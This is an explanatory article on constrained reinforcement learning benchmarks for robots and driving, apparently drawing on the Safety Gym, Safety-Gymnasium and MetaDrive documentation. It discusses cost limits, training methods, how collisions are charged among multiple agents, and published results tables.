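# Driving, multi-agent and vision tasks in constrained reinforcement learning benchmarks

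## How constrained reinforcement learning is tested, and what an interaction hazard is

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program to do a task well while keeping a measured harm under a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that acts, such as the controller of a robot or a car) takes actions in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that chooses its next action from what it observes, to increase the total reward. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions and is returned separately by the environment at every step.

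Researchers have mostly tested constrained reinforcement learning methods on one simulated robot crossing a field of obstacles. Among newer benchmarks, the driving simulator MetaDrive has traffic and roads that many learning vehicles share, and Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, includes tasks for several agents and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. It is still unclear whether these additions reveal failures that tests with a single robot could not, especially dangers that arise because agents react to one another. "Safe" has a narrower meaning in this field than in everyday use.

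### A limit on an average

The standard formal problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states an environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. When OpenAI released its Safety Gym benchmark in 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the problem for an episode of T steps like this:

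maximise over policies π: E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to: E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and d is the cost limit. In their experiments an episode lasted 1,000 steps, the cost was 1 at any step on which the robot did something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and d was 25. The limit therefore allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A robot that stays in one forbidden area for 25 steps incurs the same cost as one that clips 25 separate objects for a step each. Many papers also apply a discount, so that later costs count slightly less than earlier ones. In *CRAX*, a recent benchmark of the same family, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe a bound on expected discounted cost as the most widely adopted form. However, they report undiscounted episode totals and call a policy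 safe when its total cost stays below 25.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a policy can meet it and still be very unsafe in some of them. Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes, 95 with a cost of 0 and 5 with a cost of 500. The mean is 2,500 / 100 = 25, which meets the limit, although the robot spent half of each of the five bad episodes doing something unsafe. A policy with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode has the same mean, so it also meets the limit.

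Other constraints would separate the two policies. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a probabilistic version, which requires the total cost to stay under a bound with at least a chosen probability. With a bound of 25 and a probability of 99%, the first policy fails because only 95% of its episodes comply, while the second passes. Ray and colleagues also mention constraints on the mean cost of the worst fraction of episodes. For the worst 5%, that mean would be 500 for the first policy and 25 for the second. Most benchmark results still use the plain average, so a policy can pass despite rare but severe failures.

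### How the methods trade reward against cost

The simplest approach is reward shaping, which subtracts the cost, times a fixed weight, from the reward and then trains as usual with no explicit limit. Choosing the weight takes some guesswork. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) used 0.025 for a box-pushing task, 0.05 for a button-pressing task and 0.075 for navigation, chosen because learning went reasonably well with them. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of its benchmark, illustrates the weakness of this approach with a car that earns money per trip and pays a fixed fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Before training, nobody can tell from the size of the fine how many collisions will result.

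A Lagrangian method starts from the acceptable collision rate and lets the fine adjust itself. Write f(θ) for the expected reward of a policy with parameters θ, and g(θ) for its expected cost minus the limit d, so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means the policy complies. The method then solves

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0: f(θ) − λ g(θ)

by improving the policy and the weight λ in turn. If the policy averages a cost of 60 against a limit of 25, g is 35 and λ goes up; if it averages 15, λ comes down, though never below zero.

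Because λ builds up from past violations, it can lag behind the policy's current behavior. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues introduced a variant that sets λ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in control engineering. The controller reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing, as well as to the accumulated total. Tomilin and colleagues describe the resulting adjustment as more responsive.

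Trust-region methods instead cap how far a single update may move the policy, and search within that range for the best policy that also respects the cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the best-known example, computes its penalty from scratch at every update. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety-Gymnasium* that the approximations used in this computation can occasionally push the policy in an inappropriate direction.

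That weakness showed up in the first large comparison. Ray and colleagues tested CPO, along with Lagrangian versions of two common training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on 18 tasks. They scaled the results so that ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, scored 1 on each measure.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 |
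| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to obeying the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. On tasks with a four-legged robot, their reward fell almost to nothing. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it, so CPO's higher reward does not make up for breaking the limit. They used only three random seeds per task and hand-tuned settings, and cautioned against reading the results as the best each method could do. Cost also has to be read alongside reward, because an agent can have a low cost when it barely attempts its task.

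### Cost while learning and cost afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try dangerous things. Safe exploration is the problem of limiting the harm it does while learning, and it was the original motive for Safety Gym. This harm has to be measured differently from the safety of the finished policy.

To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred since training began divided by the total number of steps taken. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25, a run whose episodes meet the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run exactly at that threshold would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. That is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable for a real robot around people. Ray and colleagues also conceded that the measure is flawed,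 because a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe phases can score the same as a steady one.

Researchers evaluate the finished policy by its average cost per episode at or after the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, average over 128 evaluation episodes. The two measurements can give different results, because an agent may cause many collisions before it learns a careful policy. Hazards that appear only during exploration may be a passing stage of learning, but if any remain in the finished policy, the method has failed to learn to avoid them.

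### One robot, a goal and some obstacles

The most familiar test is the Goal task of Safety Gym, which Safety-Gymnasium inherited. A robot has to reach a marked spot on a flat floor. When it gets there the goal jumps to a new random place, and this goes on until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. The usual robots are Point, which moves in a plane with one control for turning and another for driving, and Car, which has two independently driven wheels. At each step the robot earns a reward proportional to the distance it has just gained on the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* gives the distance part as

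r = (D_last − D_now) β

where D is the distance to the goal before and after the step and β scales the reward.

The obstacles are hazards and vases. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can pass through, but it incurs cost while inside them. Vases are light blocks that represent fragile objects. The easier constrained level has eight hazards and one vase, which the robot can hit without incurring cost. The harder level has ten hazards and ten vases, and touching or moving a vase incurs cost. The layout changes at random every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route. The robot senses its surroundings with simulated lidar, which gives 16 readings around its body for each kind of object, and has other sensors for its own motion.

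Ray and colleagues left the cost limit to whoever designs the system, but their choice of 25 has become a convention, and so has testing one robot at a time. As recently as January 2026, the navigation experiments in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) used the Point and Car robots on two tasks, Goal and Circle. In Circle, the robot runs laps around a centre point and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary.

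Safety Gym also has moving obstacles, called gremlins. Neither level of Goal contains any, but they appear in the Button task, in which the robot must press one highlighted button after another. Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page lists four gremlins at the easier constrained level and six at the harder. In the Safety Gym source file *engine.py*, a gremlin is a small block that by default travels around a circle of radius 0.3, in an arena four units wide, and touching it has a cost of 1. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses three gremlins in its own variant of Safety Gym, and they also move in circles.

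What the Button task can test depends a good deal on whether gremlins respond to the robot. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, gremlins move by themselves in a set pattern, and physical contact can alter their motion. The page describes no way for a gremlin to sense the robot before contact, so gremlins presumably never brake for the robot or steer around it.

### When several agents act at once

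With more than one agent the formal problem becomes a constrained Markov game. Every agent picks an action, and all the actions together determine the next state. Each agent i has its own cost and its own limit dᵢ. In the version that Ji and colleagues use, all agents share one reward, and the aim is to

maximise over joint policies π = (π₁, …, πₙ): J(π)

subject to: Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i

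where J is the expected total reward and Jᵢ the expected total cost of agent i. An agent with several kinds of cost has a separate limit for each. The shared reward suits robots that work on one job. It fits drivers with different destinations less well, and for them each agent would need a reward of its own.

Under this definition, agent i's cost at each step depends on the current state and its own action. Other agents' actions affect that cost by changing the state, for instance when a car moves into a gap. The total Jᵢ therefore depends on the joint policy π, and the same policy for agent i can respect its limit with one set of partners and break it with another. Whether an agent is safe can be judged only once its partners' policies are specified. Gu and colleagues similarly note that a safe multi-agent method has to consider the safety of the other agents as well as its own, in a system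 that is itself unstable.

### From obstacles to other drivers

An interaction hazard, as a working definition, is a danger whose likelihood depends on how another decision-maker responds to the agent. Whether a benchmark can contain one depends on what surrounds the agent, and a motorway merge shows the differences. Take a car on a slip road that enters the main lane at 20 metres per second and gains 1 metre per second every second until it reaches 25. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is ordinary.)

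If all the obstacles around the car are stationary, such as a barrier at the end of the slip road or a broken-down lorry on the shoulder, the danger depends entirely on the car's own steering and speed. The Goal task is similar, since even the vases move only when the robot pushes them.

The next case adds a van in the main lane, which follows a fixed path at a constant 25 metres per second. During the five seconds the car needs to match its speed, the van gains 12.5 metres. If the van was 20 metres behind when the car pulled out, the car has room to spare, but if it was 10 metres behind, they collide. The car therefore has to learn timing, which is harder than learning where the barrier is. It doesn't have to learn how the van responds, because nothing the car does changes the van's movement unless they crash. Gremlins are also hazards of this kind, except when the agent occasionally knocks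 into one.

Suppose instead that the scripted van reacts, braking at 2 metres per second squared as soon as the car pulls out. It then gains only about 4 metres, so the 10-metre gap that previously led to a crash is now enough. A car in training may well learn this and start pushing in. Its safety then depends on the van's braking, which creates an interaction hazard: if the van starts to brake three seconds late, it has already gained 10.5 metres, and the two collide. The ordinary constrained Markov decision process still describes this situation, because a fixed braking rule is part of the environment, and the car can learn it much as it learns how its tyres grip. But tests against that one rule don't show whether the car is safe around a van that follows a different rule.

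A crash into a van adds the same cost whether the van was on a fixed path or failed to yield, so the two cases can't be distinguished from a collision count alone. To show that interaction is to blame, an experimenter has to change only how the other vehicle responds and see whether the crash rate changes.

Finally, suppose the van's controller learns too. Early in training the van brakes, so the car learns to push in. The van then learns that it arrives sooner if it closes the gap, and that some cars back off when it does. A merging policy that was safe earlier now causes crashes, although neither the road nor the policy has changed. The car may instead learn to stop at the end of the slip road and wait for a gap that nobody leaves. Its collision cost then stays at zero, and the failure appears only in its success rate, the share of episodes in which it reaches its destination.

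## What the cost signals in these benchmarks can and cannot record

Every benchmark can miss failures. For example, a collision count does not record a car that gets stuck at the end of a slip road. A benchmark's task definitions fix in advance which events add to the cost, which total they count towards, and what each agent can observe about the others. A hazard between agents that falls outside these definitions adds nothing to the cost, however often it occurs.

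MetaDrive has a safe-driving task, in which one learner drives among scripted cars and scattered obstacles, and multi-agent tasks in which every car learns. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) lists eight multi-agent entries in four families. The velocity tasks divide one robot's joints among several controllers. In the ShadowHand tasks, two robotic hands pass a ball. FreightFranka is set in an automated warehouse, and MultiGoal puts two robots in the same arena.

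| Task | Who else acts | What adds cost | Whose cost it is | What the agent senses of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive safe driving | Scripted cars that react | Hitting a car or an obstacle; by current defaults, also leaving the road | The learner's | Distances up to 50 m |
| MetaDrive multi-agent | 10 to 40 learning cars at the start | The same events by default, but with no cost limit | Each car's own | Distances up to 50 m |
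| Multi-agent velocity | Other controllers of the same body | Moving faster than a threshold | The whole robot's | Position and velocity of the shared torso |
| ShadowHand | A second hand | Forefinger joints outside a set range | The finger's joints alone decide it | Not needed to keep the limit |
| FreightFranka | Controllers with different roles | Not stated in the overview pages | Not stated | Not stated |
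| MultiGoal | A second robot | Entering hazards; at the harder level, also disturbing vases | Not stated | No lidar channel for the other robot |

### One learner on MetaDrive's roads

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) generates maps by randomly joining standard road pieces such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. Its safe-driving task scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles over these maps. The scripted cars on generated roads react to the learner by default, following rules for cruising, changing lanes and stopping in an emergency. The task can therefore contain interaction hazards as well as many ordinary obstacles.

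The amount of interaction depends on the traffic setting. In one mode, the scripted cars start driving immediately and reappear elsewhere when they finish. In another, they stand still until the learner enters a trigger zone, such as an intersection. Li and colleagues designed this second mode to produce as much interaction as possible. MetaDrive can also replay traffic recorded on real roads. Replayed cars look more realistic, but they follow their recorded paths whatever the learner does, so, like the fixed-path van in the merging example, they can't create an interaction hazard.

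In the 2021 rules, a collision with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building adds 1 to the cost at each step. A crash with a vehicle or an obstacle doesn't end the episode in this task, so the learner can drive on and crash again. Li and colleagues set the cost limit at 1 per episode, far below the limit of 25 customary in Safety Gym.

Letting the car drive on is essential to this test. In the current documentation, MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists crashing and leaving the road among the events that normally end an episode. Under those settings a car could incur a cost only once, so its total could never exceed 1. A policy that crashed in every single episode would average exactly 1 and comply with the limit. Anyone building a constrained task on the general driving environment has to switch crash termination off, as MetaDrive's *Demonstration on MultigoalIntersection*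 does for crashes with vehicles and objects. (The "goals" in that example are four ways through a junction. There is only one learner.)

The cost rule has also changed since 2021. The current default function checks whether the car has left the road, hit a vehicle or hit an object, in that order, and returns 1 at the first match. In 2021, Li and colleagues treated leaving the road as a traffic violation, with its own rate and a penalty of 5 in the reward, and didn't include it as such in their list of costs. Unless the safe-driving task overrides the newer default, a policy that runs off the road in one episode out of three now has an average cost about 0.33 higher than under the old rule, which is a third of the limit. Costs from different versions of the simulator therefore aren't directly comparable.

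Because the function stops at the first match, the cost of a step is never more than 1. A car that skids off the road into another vehicle incurs a cost of 1 for leaving the road and nothing for the collision. The total also combines different kinds of hazard. An episode cost of 5 could come from five steps against a traffic cone or from collisions with five moving cars, and only the collisions with cars would show how the learner deals with other drivers.

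The simulator returns more than the total. The sample output in the junction example has separate entries for crashes with vehicles, objects, people, buildings and sidewalks, and another for leaving the road. An experimenter could report these separately without running anything new. The documentation suggests summing the vehicle-crash entry over the steps to find how many cars the learner hit. That works when a crash ends the episode, but when the car drives on, the sum counts steps in contact, so one long scrape can be counted as several collisions.

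In 2021, the generated scenes had no pedestrians or cyclists, which Li and colleagues named as a limitation. The current documentation lists a default cost of 1 for crashing into a person, and such a crash normally ends the episode. But the cost function on the same page doesn't use this value, and neither does the reward function for generated roads. If that code is what runs, a car that hits a pedestrian on a generated road loses the reward it would have earned afterwards but incurs no cost. The reward function for recorded scenarios does include a penalty of 1 for such a crash. Cyclists have no crash category of their own. Researchers who add pedestrians to a cost-limited driving task should check this before training, because the limit may not cover them.

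### Many learners on one road

MetaDrive's multi-agent scenes are much more crowded. The roundabout and the tollgate start with 40 cars, the intersection with 30, the bottleneck with 20 and the car park with 10. There is also a version on generated maps. Every car has its own destination and earns its own reward, and a new car replaces each one that finishes or crashes. Li and colleagues designed several of the scenes so that drivers have to give way. The bottleneck forces traffic into a narrow stretch, the intersection has no protected turns, and cars in the car park may reverse to make room for others.

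These scenes should be the most likely place in the benchmarks for interaction hazards to show up, but the published comparison of methods on them reports only success rates and sets no cost limit. The cars learn from a reward that includes a penalty of 5 for crashing, which discourages collisions but does not set an acceptable number of them.

A success rate also combines opposite failures. If 75% of cars reach their destinations, the other 25% may have crashed because they drove too aggressively, or run out of time in a queue because every driver was waiting for someone else to move. Some may have left the road without encountering another car. Researchers can't tell from the success rate alone whether the drivers need to be more cautious or less.

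A stricter test is possible. The default cost function works on one vehicle at a time, so it can give each car in a multi-agent scene its own cost unless the scene overrides it. Li and colleagues also describe how to add the cones and broken-down vehicles from the safe-driving task to a multi-agent scene. However, there is no cost limit or published table of costs for these scenes.

Cars in the multi-agent scenes can sense one another only coarsely. The single learner's lidar has 240 readings and a range of 50 metres, whereas each car in these scenes has 72 readings. If the beams are evenly spaced around the car, they are 5 degrees apart instead of 1.5. At 5 degrees, the gap between neighbouring beams is 2 metres at a distance of 23 metres and about 4.4 metres at 50. A car 2 metres wide, seen from directly behind, can therefore sit between two beams at any distance from 23 to 50 metres, which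 is more than half of the lidar's range.

Each sensor reading gives only the distance to the nearest object in one direction, not what the object is or how fast it is moving. A policy would have to compare readings from successive steps to work out another car's speed. MetaDrive can supply the speed and heading of nearby vehicles, but the benchmark's standard observations don't include them. A collision between two learners could therefore result from poor sensing or bad driving, and the crash total doesn't distinguish between the two.

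### Who should incur the cost of a collision?

In the constrained Markov game that Ji and colleagues use, other drivers can affect a car's cost only by changing the state. That is enough to charge the car for a collision that another driver helped to cause. Both cars act at step t, and their actions together produce a state at step t + 1 in which the cars are touching. Each car's cost function can then read the contact from that state:

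cᵢ(s, aᵢ) = 1 if car i is touching another car in state s, and 0 otherwise

The car's own action aᵢ appears in the definition but does not affect the result. If the crash ends the episode, step t + 1 never takes place, so under the strict formula no car incurs the cost. MetaDrive avoids this by computing the cost within the same step, after the simulator has moved the vehicles.

The formula above assigns a cost to every car in contact, but a designer could choose a different rule. Suppose car A pulls out of a slip road in front of car B. B doesn't brake and runs into the back of A, and they touch for one step.

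| Rule | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge both cars | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Charge the striking car | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge the team once | Shared | Shared | 1 |

Suppose car B hits car A in three episodes out of ten, and each car has a cost limit of 0.2. The same driving can pass or fail depending on how the cost is assigned. If both cars incur the cost of each collision, both average 0.3 and fail. If only the car that hits the other incurs it, B fails and A averages zero. If the team shares a single cost, a designer might add the two limits together, and the pair would pass with an average of 0.3 against a limit of 0.4.

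The choice of rule also changes what the cars learn. When only the striking car incurs a cost, A can keep cutting in without adding to its own cost, which leaves B to prevent the crash. Assigning the cost to both gives A a reason to wait and B a reason to brake, although a car that drives carefully may then exceed its limit because others drive recklessly. A team cost gives every car some reason to avoid collisions, but with 40 cars, a learning algorithm has difficulty working out which car's action raised the total. The team can also stay within its limit while one car is involved in most of the crashes.

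MetaDrive's default cost function does not account for fault. It uses each vehicle's own crash record, so if the simulator marks both cars as crashed when they touch, both incur the cost.

A cost rule based on contact cannot identify a driver who causes a crash without being in it. If car A cuts in and car B swerves and hits car C, A receives no cost whether the rule assigns it to both cars in contact or only to the striking car. Only a team cost would affect A's training. Contact-based rules also miss another interaction hazard, in which one car forces another to brake hard without touching it.

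A limit for each car also says rather little about the road as a whole. With 40 cars and a limit of 1 each, the permitted average total is 40. A two-car collision that lasts one step uses up 2 of it, so the limits allow

40 × 1 / 2 = 20 collisions per episode, on average.

If each car in the 40-car roundabout had a cost limit of 1, every car could crash once in every episode, in 20 two-car collisions, and still count as safe. This case is hypothetical, because Li and colleagues used a limit of 1 only for the single driver. Holding the whole road to an average of one such collision per episode would require a limit of 0.05 per car. Replacement cars allow even more collisions. If 100 cars pass through during an episode, each with its own limit of 1, there could be 50 collisions without any car exceeding its limit.

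### Duration is not severity

These sums assume that each contact lasts a single step. MetaDrive adds 1 for each step of contact, so a car that scrapes along a barrier at 2 metres per second for ten steps incurs a cost of 10. A car that hits another at 20 metres per second and separates within one step incurs a cost of 1, although at the same mass it had a hundred times as much kinetic energy. Because the cost measures how long contact lasts, training a learner to reduce it encourages shorter contacts but does not directly encourage gentler ones.

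Ji and colleagues raise a related objection to Safety Gym, which by default reduces the cost of any step to 0 or 1. They argue that knocking a vase away at speed should cost more than nudging it. They also want two violations in the same step to cost more than a single violation, so that the learner can tell the two cases apart. The harder level of MultiGoal has cost terms for both contact with a vase and the vase's velocity.

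A cost that reflects severity is harder to interpret. A total of 25 might come from many light collisions or a few heavy ones, so it no longer gives the number of unsafe steps. It would probably be better to publish the number of collisions and the speed of each alongside the cost.

### Several controllers, and often one body

Most of the multi-agent tasks in Safety-Gymnasium involve no traffic. In the velocity tasks, several controllers share one simulated body. The four-legged robot Ant, for instance, can have one controller for its front legs and another for its back legs, or one for each leg. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page, the developers found speed thresholds by experiment for eight typical ways of dividing a body.

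The cost is 1 at any step on which the robot moves faster than its threshold, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines it, and 0 otherwise. For robots that move in a plane, Ji and colleagues calculate the speed from both directions of motion:

v = √(vₓ² + vᵧ²)

In the multi-agent Ant tasks, the controllers move parts of a single robot, so there is no second body to hit. The tasks meet the working definition of an interaction hazard in a narrow sense, because whether a push from the front legs takes the robot over its threshold depends on what the back legs are doing. But the controllers have no conflict of interest, since they all receive the same reward, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. Each controller also observes the torso's position and velocity as well as its own parts, so it can see the quantity that the limit applies to. Any failure is therefore a failure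 to coordinate, which is worth knowing about but is hardly evidence about drivers who compete for a gap.

In the ShadowHand tasks, a ball drops near the right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand. The left hand then puts it down at a target. The throw and the catch depend on each other, but the cost depends only on the joints of one forefinger. In the simpler version, a joint that can normally turn 20 degrees either way has to stay within 10 degrees, and each step outside that range incurs a cost of 1. The stricter version also requires two other joints of the finger, which can bend from 0 to 90 degrees, to stay between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees.

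The limits make sense because forcing the joints of a real hand can damage it, but they don't record failures of coordination between the hands. If the right hand throws wildly and the left hand drops the ball, the pair loses reward but incurs no cost, provided the finger stayed within its range. Poor coordination affects the cost only indirectly, for example when a bad throw makes the other hand reach awkwardly.

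FreightFranka is harder to classify because Safety-Gymnasium's overview doesn't give its cost rule. The overview describes it as a system of different kinds of agents, drawn from automated warehouses. Its two tasks are closing a drawer and picking up and placing an object. Without knowing whether the cost covers contact between the machine's parts, forbidden areas or something else, readers can't treat a low cost as evidence for or against interaction hazards.

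Both families allow a useful comparison between single-agent and multi-agent control. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Isaac Gym* page notes that all of these tasks also run with a single agent. An experimenter could train one controller for the whole system and several controllers for its parts under the same cost rule, then test whether dividing the control makes it harder to stay within the cost limit.

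### MultiGoal and the robot that isn't in the table

MultiGoal most resembles the familiar navigation test, with a second agent added. Two robots share an arena with a red goal and a blue goal, and each earns reward only for approaching and reaching the goal of its own colour. The easiest level has no obstacles or costs. The two harder levels have the same numbers of hazards and vases as the constrained levels of the single-robot Goal task.

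According to Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* page, robots at the two harder levels must also avoid colliding with each other. However, the tables on that page list costs only for hazards and vases, the same as for the single-robot task. Under the documented rules, two robots could collide throughout an episode and finish with a cost of zero, as long as they stayed out of the hazards and left the vases alone.

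The task's lidar has a similar gap, since no channel shows the other robot. At the harder levels each robot gets 64 readings, 16 each for the red goal, the blue goal, the hazards and the vases. The single-robot task has 48, so the only addition is a channel for the second goal. Each robot also has sensors for its own motion. For the simple Point robot, Ji and colleagues list an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. These might register a bump when it happens, but they can't give warning of one.

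Each robot can see its partner's goal, so it can tell roughly where the partner is heading, but not where it is now. If the goals move once a robot reaches them, as they do in the single-robot task, each robot can also infer where its partner was at the moment the partner's goal jumped. Inferring the partner's position from these clues would be difficult and would require memory, so a policy that acts only on its current readings couldn't do it.

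These points come from the documentation, and the program itself may do more. It could add a cost for contact between robots that the tables leave out, or include the partner's position in the robots' own observations. Reading the source code would settle both questions. A quick way to check for a contact cost is to steer two robots into each other, well away from any hazard or vase, and look at the cost returned.

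Even if the tables are complete, MultiGoal can record some interaction failures indirectly. If one robot pushes the other into a hazard, or swerves into a hazard itself after a bump, the hazard cost goes up. The single-robot task has matching obstacles, so it provides a rough baseline. Higher costs in MultiGoal would suggest that the second robot makes a difference, although the total alone wouldn't show how.

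Communication could make up for some of what the lidar leaves out. In the training method *Co2PO* (2026), an agent that predicts upcoming danger posts a summary of its position, its intended movement and a yielding signal to a board shared with other agents. Such messages would tell a robot in MultiGoal where its partner is. Whether the robots learned to use them to avoid each other would still depend on the cost signal. If it doesn't count collisions between partners, training gives the robots little reason to treat these collisions as a danger worth reporting.

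## Experiments with one learning driver among scripted traffic

In MetaDrive's safe-driving task, unlike in MultiGoal, the learner can sense the other vehicles, and hitting one adds to its cost. Researchers have trained single drivers on this task since 2021, and more recently on junctions and highways in SMARTS, another driving simulator. Their results show fairly well how often such drivers fail, but much less clearly how many of the failures happen because other cars react to the learner.

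### How MetaDrive builds a test

MetaDrive builds each map one block at a time. The generator randomly picks a block type (a straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-junction or crossroads) and its dimensions, such as the number of lanes and the curvature. It rotates the block to join one of its open ends to an open end of the road built so far, then checks whether the block crosses any existing road. If so, it discards the block and tries another. After a set number of failures, it removes the previous block and continues. Because MetaDrive can generate unlimited maps, Li and colleagues could train drivers on one set and test them on unseen maps.

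The scripted cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic engineering for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Its standard form is

acceleration = a [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv the rate at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a following time T, and an allowance for closing speed that depends on the car's maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking b. On an empty road, the car speeds up to v₀. When the gap falls below s*, it brakes.

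With the illustrative values v₀ = 20, T = 1.5 seconds, s₀ = 2 metres, a = 1 and b = 2 (not MetaDrive's own), a scripted car travelling at 15 metres per second has a desired gap of 24.5 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed. If the learner cuts in at that speed and leaves only half the gap, the formula gives braking of about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but manageable. If the learner is also 3 metres per second slower, the braking rises to about 10, close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Scripted drivers of this kind will compensate for many careless lane changes, and a learner that trains among them can come to depend on it.

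MetaDrive combines the formula with a lane-changing rule called MOBIL. Roughly, a car changes lanes when it would gain by doing so and the car behind it in the new lane wouldn't have to brake too hard. Users can make the scripted drivers more aggressive or more cautious. They can also make traffic wait at a junction until the learner arrives, so the learner can't avoid the other cars by being early or late.

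The density of the scattered obstacles determines how hard the safe-driving task is. Besides being something the learner can hit, a broken-down car in its lane forces the learner to stop or move over, and moving over may put the learner in front of a scripted car.

Besides its lidar readings, the learner receives its own speed, heading and steering angle, its distance from each side of the road, and the relative positions of checkpoints along the route, which are about 50 metres apart. Its reward is

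R = (dₜ − dₜ₋₁) + 0.1 (vₜ / v_max) + R_term

where d is the distance travelled along the lane in metres, v_max is 80 kilometres per hour, and R_term applies only at the last step. R_term is +10 for reaching the destination and −5 for ending in a crash or off the road. On a 300-metre trip, then, the distance alone earns 300 and arriving earns just 10 more. Since collisions don't end an episode in the safe-driving task, a driver that clips a cone halfway and continues doesn't incur the −5. Apart from any progress it loses, only the separate cost discourages it from hitting the cone.

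### The first results, from 2021

Li and colleagues trained each online method for 500,000 steps and repeated every run with five random seeds. Each step in collision added a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 1 per episode.

They applied reward shaping and Lagrangian penalties to two training algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC usually needs less new data because it stores and reuses past experience, while PPO learns only from recent driving. Their Lagrangian version of SAC adjusted its penalty with a PID controller. They also tested CPO, the trust-region method, and two offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings and never drive during training. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded driver's actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates how much reward each action will lead to, but lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain.

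| Method | Reward | Cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 327 | 3.38 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 197 | 3.33 | 0.21 | 1.69 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 324 | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 270 | 1.82 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Behaviour cloning | 102 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| CQL | 156 | 6.82 | 0.11 | 4.36 |

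No method that learned by driving met the cost limit of 1. The Lagrangian version of SAC performed best overall, with 44% less cost than the reward-shaping version and almost the same reward, although it completed fewer trips. Ray and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Safety Gym, where Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of their reward.

Behaviour cloning was the only entry that met the cost limit, but it reached its destination in only 1% of episodes. Reward mostly measures distance, so cost divided by reward gives a rough collision rate per distance driven. The last column of the table shows this rate per 100 units of reward, or very roughly per 100 metres. By this measure, behaviour cloning was about as dangerous as SAC with reward shaping, the fastest learner in the group. Behaviour cloning had a lower total cost because it covered less than a third of the distance.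 A car that never moved would have an even lower cost, since IDM traffic would normally stop behind it.

CPO's result needs similar caution. It had the lowest average cost of the online methods, but its success rate varied between seeds by 0.29 around an average of 0.21. Some runs must have produced reasonable drivers while others hardly completed a trip, so the average doesn't describe either group well. The costs of CPO and the two Lagrangian methods differ by at most 0.19, well within the spread between seeds, so their order means little.

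The poor offline results are partly due to the data. Li and colleagues gave both methods about 36,000 recorded steps of human driving with a 97% success rate. A copied policy makes small errors that take the car into positions competent human drivers rarely reach, where it has no examples to follow. In the same group's earlier work, which used 300,000 steps from a well-trained PPO driver, CQL reached a 72% success rate, against 13% for behaviour cloning. More data helped CQL a great deal, but those success rates were reported without matching costs, so they don't establish that the CQL driver was safe.

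### Costs during training and on new roads

Unlike offline methods, drivers that learn by driving incur costs during training. For SAC with reward shaping, Li and colleagues found that the cost per episode peaked when the driver was improving fastest. Plausibly, it learned to cover ground before it learned to avoid obstacles. A driver that hardly moves meets few obstacles, so collisions should rise somewhat once it starts moving.

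Li and colleagues describe the Lagrangian version of SAC as staying within the cost limit during training, but its average cost in the final test was 1.90. Both can be true because the test used new maps. In a separate experiment, they trained PPO drivers, with reward shaping and with a Lagrangian penalty, on training sets of different sizes. Drivers trained on only a few scenes also had low costs on those scenes and high costs on unfamiliar ones, and the gap narrowed as the number of training scenes grew.

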